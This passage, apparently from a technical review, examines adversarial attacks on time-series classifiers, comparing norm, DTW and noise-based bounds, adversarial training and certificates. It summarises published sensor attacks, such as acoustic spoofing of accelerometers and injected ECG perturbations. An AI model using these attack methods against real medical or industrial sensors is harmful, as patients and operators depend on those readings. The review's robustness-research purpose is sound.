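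Research on forecasting supports changing a reading the same way in every window that contains it. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* considers windows of 96 time steps that advance one step at a time, so a reading can appear in 96 inputs. Its attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and then chooses one change for that reading. On data from electricity transformers, this raised the squared error of four networks by 10.9% on average. The best earlier attack gave the same reading conflicting values in different windows. When the experiment kept one of those values at random for each reading, that attack raised the error by 6.4%.

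Consistency alone does not make an attack feasible in real time. The summed gradients include those from windows that end after the reading being perturbed, so the attacker must know later data. The experiment also limits each perturbation to 10% of the reading's value, which is hard to justify physically because a reading of zero cannot change at all and converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the permitted perturbations.

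### Bounds from measured uncertainty

Physicists often know the uncertainty of each measurement, and they can use it directly as the scale of a distance. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, did this for classifiers in particle physics. If $s_{i,t}$ is the uncertainty of one reading, their distance is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}\Big(\frac{P_{i,t}}{s_{i,t}}\Big)^2.$$

The attack minimises η plus a term that falls as the network's score for its original label falls. A large change to an imprecise reading can add less to η than a small change to a precise one. One target was a network that identifies tau neutrinos in recordings from IceCube, a detector of 5,160 light sensors in the Antarctic ice. The attack on this network altered only entries in which a sensor had recorded light.

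For correlated readings, Flek and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with $P^\top \Sigma^{-1} P$, where P is written as one long column and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This measure is a gradual version of the CERN noise model. If the budgets of 0.10 and 0.02 were standard deviations instead of hard limits, moving the two channels in opposite directions would give a value 51 times as large as moving them together by the same amount.

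Flek and colleagues also multiply all the uncertainties by a common factor and record the factor at which the label changes. The label is robust if this factor is far above 1, and doubtful if it is 1 or less, because the change is then within the known measurement error. If the uncertainties are unknown, the factor can still rank inputs, but it has no statistical meaning.

Even when the uncertainties are accurate, a small η means only that noise of this total size is ordinary. It doesn't give the probability that noise will change the label, because random noise would rarely take the form that an attack finds.

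### Smoothness and other physical constraints

Noise levels limit how far a reading can move but often say nothing about how fast the perturbation may vary. On ECGs, ordinary PGD leaves square-wave artefacts that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed them by smoothing the perturbation inside the attack. The attacker adjusts a rough pattern θ, and the altered signal is

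$$X' = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \theta * K_k,$$

where the asterisk stands for a moving weighted average and each $K_k$ is a bell-shaped set of weights. Han and colleagues used five sets, covering 5 to 19 neighbouring readings. PGD updates θ and clips it to ±ε.

The weights in each set add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±ε, and the permitted signals are a subset of the $l_\infty$ neighbourhood. If θ alternates between +ε and −ε from one reading to the next, averaging with these five sets of weights reduces it to about 4% of its size, but it leaves a slow drift almost unchanged.

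Even when restricted to smooth perturbations, the attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The network was a 13-layer convolutional model that had won a public competition on heart rhythms. After adding random noise to the perturbations and smoothing them again, Han and colleagues could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. This tolerance of small errors matters for physical attacks, which never reproduce a planned perturbation exactly.

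Other attacks penalise roughness without forbidding it. *Fre-CW* credits Pialla and colleagues with adding a smoothness penalty to the iterated gradient attack, and Gu and colleagues cite a method based on the lasso, a penalty on absolute values. *ECGadv* (2019) uses a measure of smoothness as the distance in its attacks on ECG classifiers and reports a success rate of 99.9%.

These methods mostly aim to make the change hard to see. A physical bound would have to base the permitted speed of change on the sensor's electronics or the filter in the pipeline, and the result might not look smooth to a person. A smoothness constraint also still allows slow perturbations, which did the most damage in Tiwari's ECG and EEG experiments.

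Physical constraints can link channels as well as time steps. In recordings of a moving body, the distance between two joints on the same bone must stay constant. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (2023) imposes this rule together with a limit on changes over time. These constraints made the attack on the forecasting network somewhat weaker but kept the altered poses natural.

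### Interference with real sensors

Hardware experiments show how much software tests can differ from what an attacker achieves. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) designed a short perturbation to make a network mislabel individual heartbeats, then added it electrically to the readings of an ECG sensor.

The pipeline restricts such an attacker in several ways. A filter removes frequencies outside the range of interest, the attacker cannot time the signal precisely, and a large disturbance makes the software detect heartbeats that never happened. Ono and colleagues therefore trained the perturbation at random positions, penalised frequencies that the filter would remove and limited its height. The perturbation succeeded up to 65.4% of the time in software, but only in three to five of 40 attempts (about 8% to 13%) on the hardware.

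*ECGadv* reported a 99.64% success rate for perturbations designed to survive filtering and poor timing, but according to Ono and colleagues, earlier work on ECGs had been limited to software simulations. The two studies also attacked different tasks, so the clearest evidence of the gap is the drop within Ono and colleagues' own experiment.

Motion sensors can be much easier to disturb. An accelerometer measures how far a tiny mass on springs moves, and sound can move that mass too. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers in an acoustic chamber. Sound produced false vibration readings in 15 of them and a false constant acceleration in 13. The largest false reading was 7.9 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful acoustic attacks on the accelerometers in virtual- and augmented-reality headsets.

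Both studies model the measured signal as the true acceleration plus an acoustic term. The perturbation is therefore additive, as in a norm-bounded attack, but its size and form depend on the device. Some sensor models responded on all three axes and others on only one, so a realistic bound would need a separate budget for each axis, set to zero where the sensor does not respond.

A bound could also limit how long a change lasts. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that attackers often controlled the readings for only one or two seconds. At 50 readings a second, that is 50 to 100 of the 128 readings in one of the UCI phone windows. This limit would apply to only some sensors, because Trippel and colleagues could sustain the false constant accelerations indefinitely.

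Some physical changes do not fit a definition that compares an original signal with an altered one. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, made deliberate changes to a factory fan whose vibration, speed, temperature and current formed seven channels. After they moved the vibration sensor by about 5 mm and turned it by about 15 degrees, their best network classified 50.4% of the windows as normal and 35.8% as a cracked support. This is clearly a robustness problem, but nobody can record the same minute with the sensor in both positions, so there is no X to compare with X′ and no distance to bound.

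Other changes in that study altered the machine as well as the measurement. With a small magnet on the impeller, the network classified 89.3% of windows as showing an unbalanced impeller. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count this as confusion, but the magnet did unbalance the impeller. Some physically real changes should change the classifier's output.

### Comparability and deliberate attackers

Critics can fairly object that a bound of this kind applies to only one installation. A robust accuracy of 0.794 at CERN cannot be compared with a result for a wristband, and another laboratory with different monitors would need new noise measurements. Researchers cannot set such a bound for many benchmarks, because the windows come already cut or normalised, with little information about the sensor. Those who want to compare training methods across datasets therefore have good reason to keep using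 norms.

Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by reporting robust accuracy at several multiples of the measured noise, as Fink and colleagues did at three budgets, and adding the result for a plain norm bound in the same pipeline. The noise would still differ between systems, but readers could see how much margin each classifier has. Comparability matters less to the owner of a single system than whether the budget is right.

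The more serious objection is that an attacker's changes have little in common with noise. Noise budgets come from recordings made when nobody was interfering. For an accelerometer whose ordinary noise is well below 0.1 g, a budget based on that noise would exclude nearly every change that Trippel and colleagues produced with sound. An attacker may also break the correlations found in noise. At CERN, ordinary disturbances move both channels together, but tampering with one monitor would move only its channel, and the budget of 0.02 restricts that kind of change. The result for the plain $l_\infty$ bound, 0.669, is a better guide to that threat than 0.794, although it still assumes that the tampering is no larger than the noise.

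Raising the budget to match the strongest attacker is not always useful. If an attacker can add several g to an accelerometer's output, the readings may no longer contain enough information about the wearer's movement for any classifier to label them correctly. Robust accuracy would then be close to zero for every network, and the sensor itself would have to be changed. Trippel and colleagues propose better amplifiers and filters, and changes to sample timing that reduce some of the interference.

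A noise budget can also overstate a threat. PGD has access to the whole window and uses the network's gradients to set every reading, while the attackers in Ono and colleagues' experiment could not control when their signal arrived. Engineers therefore need separate bounds for faults and attackers, each based on measurements of what that source can do. Fink and colleagues measured only the noise for the CERN classifier.

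## Whether the true label survives inside the bound

Even a bound based on careful measurements can contain signals of another class if the classes are close enough. Every choice of distance therefore relies on truth proximity, the assumption that all signals in a window's neighbourhood share its true label. Critics of norms argue that this assumption fails for time series, and they cite the distances between recorded windows as evidence.

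### Distances between classes

Belkhouja and colleagues and Belkhouja and Doppa compared the gaps between classes with the size of successful attacks:

| Dataset | Channels × time steps | Some windows of different classes are within | Size of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM | 3 × 200 | $l_2$ distance 2 | ε of at least 2 for PGD or the fast gradient sign method to succeed on over 70% of windows |
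| Chlorine Concentration | 1 × 166 | $l_2$ distance 0.3 | about 0.3 on average for the fast gradient sign method |
| HAPT | 6 × 200 | $l_\infty$ distance 1.5 | 1.5 or more in several Carlini-Wagner attacks |

They conclude that a norm-bounded attack can produce a signal that really belongs to another class. Partly for this reason, they kept ε below 1 in one set of experiments and below 0.4 in the other.

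The comparison in the first two rows is valid only if ε limits the $l_2$ norm. The fast gradient sign method usually limits the change to each reading instead. In that case, ε = 0.3 permits an $l_2$ change of 3.9 on Chlorine Concentration, and ε = 2 permits 49 on WISDM. The perturbations would be many times larger than the gaps between classes, which would strengthen the case against these values of ε.

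The figures show that close pairs exist, but not how many windows have a close neighbour of another class. A single mislabelled window could create such a pair. It would be more informative to report each window's distance to the nearest window of another class, and the share of windows for which the attack exceeded that distance.

### From a close neighbour to a relabelled example

Suppose X and Z are correctly labelled WISDM windows of different classes, at an $l_2$ distance of 2 from each other. The neighbourhood of X with radius 2 then contains at least one signal, Z, whose true label differs from that of X. An adversarial example found in that neighbourhood may still have the same true label as X.

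A WISDM window has 600 readings, so an attacker can change it in 600 independent directions. If the attacker moves X by 2 at right angles to the direction of Z, the altered signal is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83$ from Z, which is further than X was. The altered signal could still have lost its original label, because Z's class may extend well beyond Z, but the distance between X and Z alone can't show whether it did.

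An attack, however, changes the signal in a direction that raises the score of another class, rather than at random. The more the network has learned about the real difference between the classes, the more likely this change is to move the signal towards the other class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an example from small photographs. Perturbations of up to 32/255 per pixel, computed with a network that resisted only very small changes, could gradually turn an image of one class into an image of another. An altered signal that fools a robust network may therefore be more likely to have lost its true label than one that fools an ordinary network.

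Close pairs matter more for certificates than for attacks, because a certificate of radius 2 for X would prove that the classifier mislabels X or Z.

### Maps of the classes

The case for DTW also relies on maps of recorded windows, which Belkhouja and colleagues made with multidimensional scaling. This method places each window as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match the original distances as closely as possible. The classes of the SC dataset formed tighter groups under DTW than under $l_2$. Under $l_1$ and $l_\infty$, the classes overlapped substantially in both SC and a second dataset, Plane. Belkhouja and colleagues infer that an altered signal is more likely to stay in its true class under DTW.

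A flat map cannot preserve all DTW distances. The earlier signals A = (0,1,1,1) and B = (0,0,0,1) are at DTW distance 0 from each other but at distances 3 and 1 from C = (0,0,0,2). A and B would have to occupy the same point but lie at different distances from C. The maps also show only recorded windows, while an attack can produce signals that fall between them, where the true labels are unknown.

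Both datasets have a single channel, and the multichannel results are less favourable. Belkhouja and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier under DTW mislabelled 44% of the windows in Epilepsy, 62% in AtrialFibrillation, 37% in Heartbeat, 25% in RacketSports and 15% in ERing. On Epilepsy, letting the ten nearest windows vote raised the error rate to 68%. Many windows in these datasets evidently have close DTW neighbours of another class. The same test with Euclidean distance would show whether norms do better.

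### What containment implies

Because the DTW neighbourhood contains the whole squared-Euclidean one at the same δ, it also contains every relabelled signal there, and possibly others.

The close pairs that are evidence against norms are therefore evidence against DTW too. Two WISDM windows at an $l_2$ distance of 2 have a squared distance of 4, so their DTW distance is at most 4. The two Chlorine Concentration windows have a DTW distance of at most 0.09. The experiments probably summed unsquared distances, in which case the argument still holds, but the upper bound is the sum of the unsquared distances at equal times instead of the squared Euclidean distance.

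This conflicts with a diagram that Belkhouja and colleagues use to explain their approach. The diagram shows the Euclidean neighbourhood of a signal extending into another class, while the DTW neighbourhood does not. Their theorem makes this impossible when both neighbourhoods use the same δ. DTW can exclude the signals from the other class only with a smaller δ or an additional restriction.

Restricting the DTW alignment path to a band is not enough to preserve the true label, because the band excludes only signals that unrestricted DTW had added to the Euclidean neighbourhood. At any fixed δ, a band of zero width gives squared Euclidean distance and admits the fewest relabelled signals.

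Statistical features have a similar problem. A bound of ε on the mean and standard deviation admits every relabelled signal that an $l_\infty$ bound of ε admits, though bounds on skewness or kurtosis may exclude some of them. By contrast, the noise model that Fink and colleagues used at CERN permits only part of an $l_\infty$ neighbourhood of 0.12, so it cannot admit more relabelled signals than that neighbourhood does.

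### Choosing comparable bounds

Comparing two distances at the same δ is unfair because that choice determines which neighbourhood is larger. Researchers could instead choose a harmless change that the classifier must ignore, give each distance the smallest δ that allows it, and then check each neighbourhood for signals whose true label has changed.

Suppose the earlier rhythm of two cycles a second comes from someone walking, and the harmless change is starting the recording one reading later. The bound is then about 24 for squared Euclidean distance and at most 0.75 for DTW, and neither neighbourhood contains the other.

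Suppose the classifier has to detect a limp. If one step has half its usual force in all three channels, the squared Euclidean distance from the regular rhythm is about 19, which is within the bound of 24. The DTW distance is well above its bound of 0.75, because changing the timing cannot remove a difference in height. But a limp may instead be a step that comes a tenth of a second late, followed by a quick one that makes up the time. The DTW distance is then very small, while the Euclidean distance is well above its bound. So even with fair bounds, the safer distance depends on how the classes differ.

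Researchers can also compare distances without choosing a harmless change. For each δ, they can calculate the share of same-class pairs and the share of different-class pairs whose windows lie within δ of each other. As δ grows, a good distance includes many same-class pairs before it includes any different-class pairs. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve that doesn't depend on the units of δ, although it still describes recorded windows rather than altered ones.

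Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every signal is closer to all signals of its own class than to any signal of another class. Consider the pulse (0,0,1,0,0) in a task where a pulse at any time is a gesture and a flat line is not. Its squared Euclidean distance is 2 to the later pulse (0,0,0,1,0) but only 1 to the flat line, so Euclidean distance is misaligned. The corresponding DTW distances are 0 and 1, so DTW orders these signals correctly. DTW is misaligned, however, when the task is to detect a delayed heartbeat, because it can assign a distance of 0 between a delayed beat and a normal one.

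They also prove that finding a fully aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Every practical distance will therefore fail on some inputs in a difficult task, and researchers can only choose one whose failures matter little.

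### Failures of sensitivity and of invariance

Misalignment between the distance and the true label can lead to two kinds of error. The classifier may change its prediction when the true label stays the same (a sensitivity failure), or keep its prediction when the true label changes (an invariance failure). The usual definition of an adversarial example requires a change of prediction, so it excludes invariance failures.

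*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with the extreme case of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Such a classifier has no sensitivity failures, but it misses every change of class.

A less obvious example uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere a point lies on, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can cause a sensitivity failure by moving a point around the outer sphere, putting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also cause an invariance failure by moving a point on the inner sphere outward along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A test for only one kind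 of failure would therefore find nothing wrong on one of the spheres.

Preparing the data can cause the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. It resists most small changes in brightness, but two images that people read as different digits can become identical before they reach the network. In the bridge example, z-normalisation can also make pulses on opposite sides of the weight limit identical.

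The experiments on both kinds of failure used images of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues took a test image, found the closest training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within the bound. They also altered some images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

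| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | New digit, automatic attack | New digit, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a bound of 0.4. The proof was correct, but the bound included images that people read as other digits. The network gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label, as the certificate would suggest, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the images altered by hand.

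Networks trained to resist larger perturbations agreed with people less often. When a perturbation within a bound of 0.4 made people see a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time and the defended networks 8% to 27%. This is partly because a dataset can contain a feature that predicts the label well and is hard to alter, but does not determine the true class. A network that relies on this feature has high robust accuracy on the test set but misses real changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the risk is higher when the dataset is cleaner and less varied than the real task. Many of the small time-series archives fit that description.

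The experiment would be easy to adapt to signals. Researchers could take a window, find the closest window of another class after allowing for a harmless shift in time, and move the first towards the second until it reached the bound. It would be harder to find someone who could judge whether the true label had changed.

### Specialists reading altered electrocardiograms

ECGs are among the few sensor signals that people learn to read. Han and colleagues showed 250 pairs of recordings to two specialists, one in general medicine and one in the heart's electrical activity. Each pair contained an original single-lead ECG and a version with a smooth perturbation that had changed the network's label. On average, the specialists judged that the two recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs and to different classes in the other 1.4%. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices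 found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) gives the same figure for the version published in *Nature Medicine*.

This is the most direct evidence that small, smooth changes can preserve a signal's true label. But the specialists compared two traces that looked alike and did not diagnose the altered one on its own. Han and colleagues describe no control pairs from different classes, so someone who always answered "same" would have scored 100%. A stronger test would include such pairs, or show each altered recording alone and compare its diagnosis with the original's.

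In a separate task, the specialists tried to pick out the altered recording in each pair. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were right for 95% of the pairs with ordinary PGD and 62% of those with smooth perturbations. On the smooth ones, the specialist in the heart's electrical activity scored 65% and the other scored 59%. These scores measure how noticeable the alterations were, so they don't establish whether the diagnosis changed.

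The result also applies only to the changes that Han and colleagues tested. They suggest that people are robust because they rely on coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave, a small bump before each beat. A small, smooth $l_\infty$ perturbation hardly affects either feature. But a DTW bound can permit large changes in the time between beats, so the 1.4% figure is not evidence that the true label stays the same within a DTW bound.

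In a later study of realism, *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists tried to tell real ECGs from ones generated by a neural network. They were right for 52%, 44% and 44% of 50 recordings, about what guessing would give. The generated signals were not adversarial, and a realistic ECG can still show the wrong disease. Physicians in the study also assessed whether generated recordings showed a heart attack, which is closer to testing whether an altered signal keeps its true label.

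*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* points out that noise affects clinicians' readings as well as automated ones. If a doctor changes a diagnosis after noise is added, the noise may have made the trace harder to read without giving it the features of another disease. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this with an extra category for inputs that nobody can label, and they do not count a move into it as an invariance failure. A study of ECGs should give doctors the same option.

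### Measuring camouflage with the classes themselves

When no expert is available, researchers can compare an altered signal with the recorded classes. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *TSFool* (2024), propose a measure called the Camouflage Coefficient. Let $m_i$ be the average of all test windows in the original class i, and $d_i$ the average distance of those windows from $m_i$. Define $m_j$ and $d_j$ in the same way for the class j that the network predicts. The coefficient of an altered signal X′ is

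$$C(X') = \frac{\|X'-m_i\|/d_i}{\|X'-m_j\|/d_j}.$$

A low value means that the signal is still relatively close to its original class. Wang and colleagues regard an attack with a value above 1 as a partial failure, since the altered signal is then closer to the class that the network predicted and the prediction is no longer surprising. These are some of their averages over ten single-channel datasets:

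| Attack | Perturbation, relative to the data's range | Camouflage Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 37.1% | 1.08 |
| PGD | 22.7% | 0.99 |
| Transfer from another network | 7.7% | 1.20 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| TSFool | 4.6% | 0.81 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.0% | 0.88 |

The size of a perturbation evidently does not determine the coefficient. TSFool was designed to keep the coefficient low. It finds a misclassified window that resembles the rest of its class, then moves a similar, correctly classified window towards it until the prediction changes. Both windows belong to the same class, so the signals between them often will too. This isn't guaranteed, because averaging two signals that each have one pulse, at different times, gives a signal with two half-height pulses.

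The coefficient has the same problem with timing. If the members of a class are pulses at different times, their average is a low, wide bump that resembles none of them. The coefficient also depends on how varied each class is. Suppose the windows of class i are at an average distance of 1 from their centre, and those of class j are at an average distance of 5 from theirs. A signal at distance 2 from the first centre and 6 from the second has a coefficient of 2/1.2, or about 1.67, even though it is three times closer to the first.

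Computing the same measure on the unaltered windows would provide a useful baseline. On DPOAG, one of the ten datasets, even TSFool's average was 1.60, with a perturbation of only 4.9%. Changes that small are unlikely to have moved the signals that far, which suggests that many of the originals were probably already closer to the other class by this measure. A value above 1 is therefore a reason to check a signal, but it does not prove that the label has changed.

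Wang and colleagues also asked 65 volunteers to compare signals from ECG200, which has two classes. The volunteers saw each of seven signals altered by TSFool plotted over its original class and over the class the network predicted, and chose the better fit. Most chose the original class for five of the signals and the predicted class for the other two. In total, 258 votes went to the original class and 164 to the predicted one, with 33 neutral. When the volunteers compared TSFool's signals with PGD's, they judged TSFool's a better fit to the original class in all seven cases, by 396 votes to 45 in total.

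The volunteers judged resemblance rather than diagnosing heart conditions, so their votes don't establish the true labels. But the votes give some reason for caution about assuming that the true label survives. Most volunteers agreed with the network's classification on two of the seven signals, even though the attack was designed to keep signals close to their original class.

### Better judges for other signals

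For most sensor data, the experimenter judges whether the altered series keeps its true label. Fink and colleagues describe their altered CERN trace as visually and semantically unchanged outside the attacked region. That was a qualitative assessment of one trace, and it does not cover the 16 windows inside the region, where the network's label changed.

Simulated data would allow a more objective test. If researchers know the rule that generated each class, they can calculate how likely an altered signal is under each rule and label it accordingly, without relying on human judgment. The answer would be exact for the simulation but might not hold for real sensor data.

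*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* warns that the perturbations in earlier attacks may not suit all time series. Handwriting can be used to test whether the label survives on real multichannel signals, because almost anyone can read the character that a pen's path draws. Researchers could alter the same characters within a norm bound, a DTW bound and a feature bound, each just large enough to admit the natural variation between two attempts by the same writer. Volunteers would then name each character or mark it as unreadable. The share of characters given a new name under each bound would directly estimate how often that bound fails to preserve the label.

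## Whether the distance changes what training and certificates deliver

Adversarial training gives each altered window the label of its original, so if the bound admits signals of another class, the network learns wrong labels for them. For this reason, Belkhouja and Doppa, and also Belkhouja and colleagues, expected norm-bounded examples to lower accuracy on ordinary data and examples based on statistical features or DTW to do better.

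In its usual form, adversarial training looks for the network parameters w that solve

$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{X'\,:\,\mathrm{DIST}(X',X_i)\le\delta} L_w(X', y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on window i, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. DIST appears only in the attack, where it determines which signals the network trains on.

### Accuracy on unaltered windows

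Training on TSA-STAT examples raised accuracy on unaltered test windows from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control, a single-channel dataset with six classes. It raised a different network's accuracy from 83% to 96% on Chlorine Concentration. Belkhouja and Doppa report no dataset on which this training lowered accuracy. Training on norm-based examples generally did lower it, and examples from the fast gradient sign method did worst.

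DTW-AR raised accuracy on Heartbeat from 70% to 75%, while each norm-based method lowered accuracy on at least one dataset. Belkhouja and colleagues also compared DTW-AR with random warping, which deletes a random share of the time steps and stretches the rest back to the original length. Random warping changes the timing without looking for errors in the network. The table gives accuracy on unaltered windows after each kind of training:

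| Dataset | Standard training | With random warping | With DTW-AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| ERing | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The gain is about ten of the 205 test windows on Heartbeat and about four of 138 on Epilepsy. The results favour DTW-AR over random warping, but they don't isolate the effect of the distance, because DTW-AR also searches for the network's errors.

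The comparison with norms has a similar problem, because the norm-based attacks had small limits on ε, while neither DTW-AR nor TSA-STAT had a stated bound. DTW-AR training also mixed examples made with many settings. The networks were therefore trained on perturbations that differed in size and variety as well as in the distance used to make them.

The main network in both studies was small, with one convolutional layer of 66 filters and one large fully connected layer. A network this small may lose accuracy on ordinary windows when it also has to fit altered ones, even if every label is right. The drop in accuracy after norm-based training is therefore weak evidence that the altered windows had wrong labels.

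A comparison by Belkhouja and colleagues suggests that an attack's search method, as well as its distance, affects how well adversarial training works. DTW-AR could still fool networks trained on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack with soft-DTW, but networks trained on DTW-AR examples resisted the soft-DTW attack. Both attacks measure change by warping, so the difference probably comes from DTW-AR's random paths or the size of its perturbations.

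Training only on warped signals outside the Euclidean neighbourhood did not work well either. Results were worst when the reward for Euclidean distance was always above zero, because the networks learned too little about small ordinary perturbations. When the reward was always zero, the networks could not resist every DTW-AR attack, and combining the two settings gave the best results.

### RO-TS and the global alignment kernel

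Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa came closer to isolating the effect of the distance in another study, *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022). They built the attack into the training objective and ran the same training with two distances. Their method, RO-TS (RObust Training for Time-Series), uses the global alignment kernel, a relative of DTW.

DTW keeps only the cheapest alignment path between two signals. The kernel adds up a contribution from every path, with cheap paths counting most:

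$$k(X,Z) = \sum_{P} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{cost}_P(X,Z)}{\nu}\Big), \qquad D(X,Z) = -\nu \log k(X,Z).$$

The path costs here are sums of unsquared distances between columns. The constant ν controls how much the higher-cost paths count. For X = (0,1) and Z = (0,2), there are three paths, with costs 1, 2 and 3, so the DTW distance is 1. With ν = 1, the kernel is $e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3} \approx 0.553$ and D is about 0.59. With ν = 0.1, the lowest-cost path dominates and D is almost exactly 1. In general, D never exceeds the DTW distance and is smaller by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of paths.

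D changes smoothly when the optimal path switches, which makes it easier to use with gradients than DTW. But a signal's distance from itself under D is not zero. For a flat window of ten steps, all roughly 1.5 million paths have a total of zero, so the window's distance from itself is about −14.2ν. A fixed limit on D would therefore be hard to interpret.

RO-TS replaces the limit with a penalty:

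$$\min_w \; \max_{P_1,\ldots,P_N} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[L_w(X_i+P_i,\, y_i) - \lambda\, D(X_i,\, X_i+P_i)\Big].$$

Here each $P_i$ is a perturbation. The attacker maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance. Training alternates between a step that improves the network and one that strengthens the perturbations.

Adding up every path would take time proportional to T² at each step, so RO-TS samples a few paths instead. The sample gives unbiased estimates of k and its gradient, but the penalty needs the gradient divided by k, and the ratio of these estimates is biased. RO-TS therefore keeps a running average of k for each training window, which steadies the estimate and reduces the time per step to be proportional to T. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that this procedure converges under an assumption about the shape of the loss that deep networks may not satisfy. In their experiments,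 training settled within about 150 iterations on most datasets.

With Euclidean distance in place of D, the networks were significantly less robust on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports and about equally robust on Synthetic Control and ArticularyWordRecognition. This is the best evidence in the three studies that the distance itself affects training. However, the tests used only Gaussian noise, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. They included no warped signals, although the kernel was chosen for its insensitivity to timing.

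Surprisingly, training with a warping distance protected better against norm-based attacks than training with Euclidean distance did. One possible explanation is that the two distances have different scales, so the same λ can permit much larger perturbations under one than under the other. Comparing networks trained on perturbations of equal average size would test this explanation.

### Why a defended network needs fresh attacks

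Higher accuracy on unaltered windows doesn't show that a network resists attack. To measure resistance, Belkhouja and colleagues took altered signals that had fooled the undefended network and checked whether the DTW-AR-trained network gave them their original labels. The table compares the result with the same network's accuracy on unaltered and randomly warped windows:

| Dataset | Unaltered | Randomly warped | DTW-AR examples |
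|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 42% | 38% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| ERing | 96% | 90% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 75% | 72% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 80% | 92% |

The last column cannot be robust accuracy, because the network was more accurate on the adversarial examples than on the originals for four of the five datasets, and robust accuracy is never higher than accuracy on unaltered windows.

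The network may have learned to recognise the attack. Heartbeat has two classes, so an attack that targets the wrong class always pushes the signal away from the right one. A network that detects the direction of the push can infer the original label without having learned anything about heart sounds. Both papers mention this risk, known as label leaking, as a reason to keep norm-based perturbations small, but it applies to other perturbations too.

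Random warps are an easy test, but the middle column shows that they lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on DTW-AR examples by three to six percentage points. Networks trained with random warping lost at most three points on the same test, though they were less accurate overall on three of the datasets. Training on DTW-AR examples evidently did not make the networks insensitive to changes in timing.

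A retrained network can classify old adversarial examples correctly without becoming any harder to attack. Suppose a classifier chooses class A when the first reading is positive, and the window (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A. The attack changes it to (−0.1, 0.5). After retraining, the classifier uses the second reading instead, so it labels the old adversarial example correctly. An attacker who examines the new classifier will change the window to (0.5, −0.1), which is no further from the original, so the network is as fragile as before.

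*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* describes an earlier family of defences that disrupted the gradients attackers use, until researchers designed attacks to get around them. A convincing test of a network trained with DTW-AR would therefore rerun the attack using that network's own gradients, with many alignment paths and a stated δ.

Reused adversarial examples provide stronger evidence when they fool a network than when they fail. DTW-AR examples fooled networks trained with PGD even though the attacker had no access to those networks, and a new attack on the same networks could only find more errors. If the altered signals kept their true labels, the evidence that norm-based training leaves networks vulnerable to other changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that DTW-AR training protects them.

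Some studies test the defence more directly. Fink and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of their fine-tuned CERN network at three noise budgets. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* tested its defended classifiers with PGD under several $l_2$ bounds. Both limited the changes to sample values, so they don't show how well training on warped signals or statistical features works against a fresh attack.

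### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A certificate removes the need to choose a strong enough attack. The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier f with a smoothed one, g. To label a window X, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

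Suppose f gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves X by an $l_2$ distance r, the noisy copies move too, and some of them may cross into a region where f gives another label. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. The share with label A then falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

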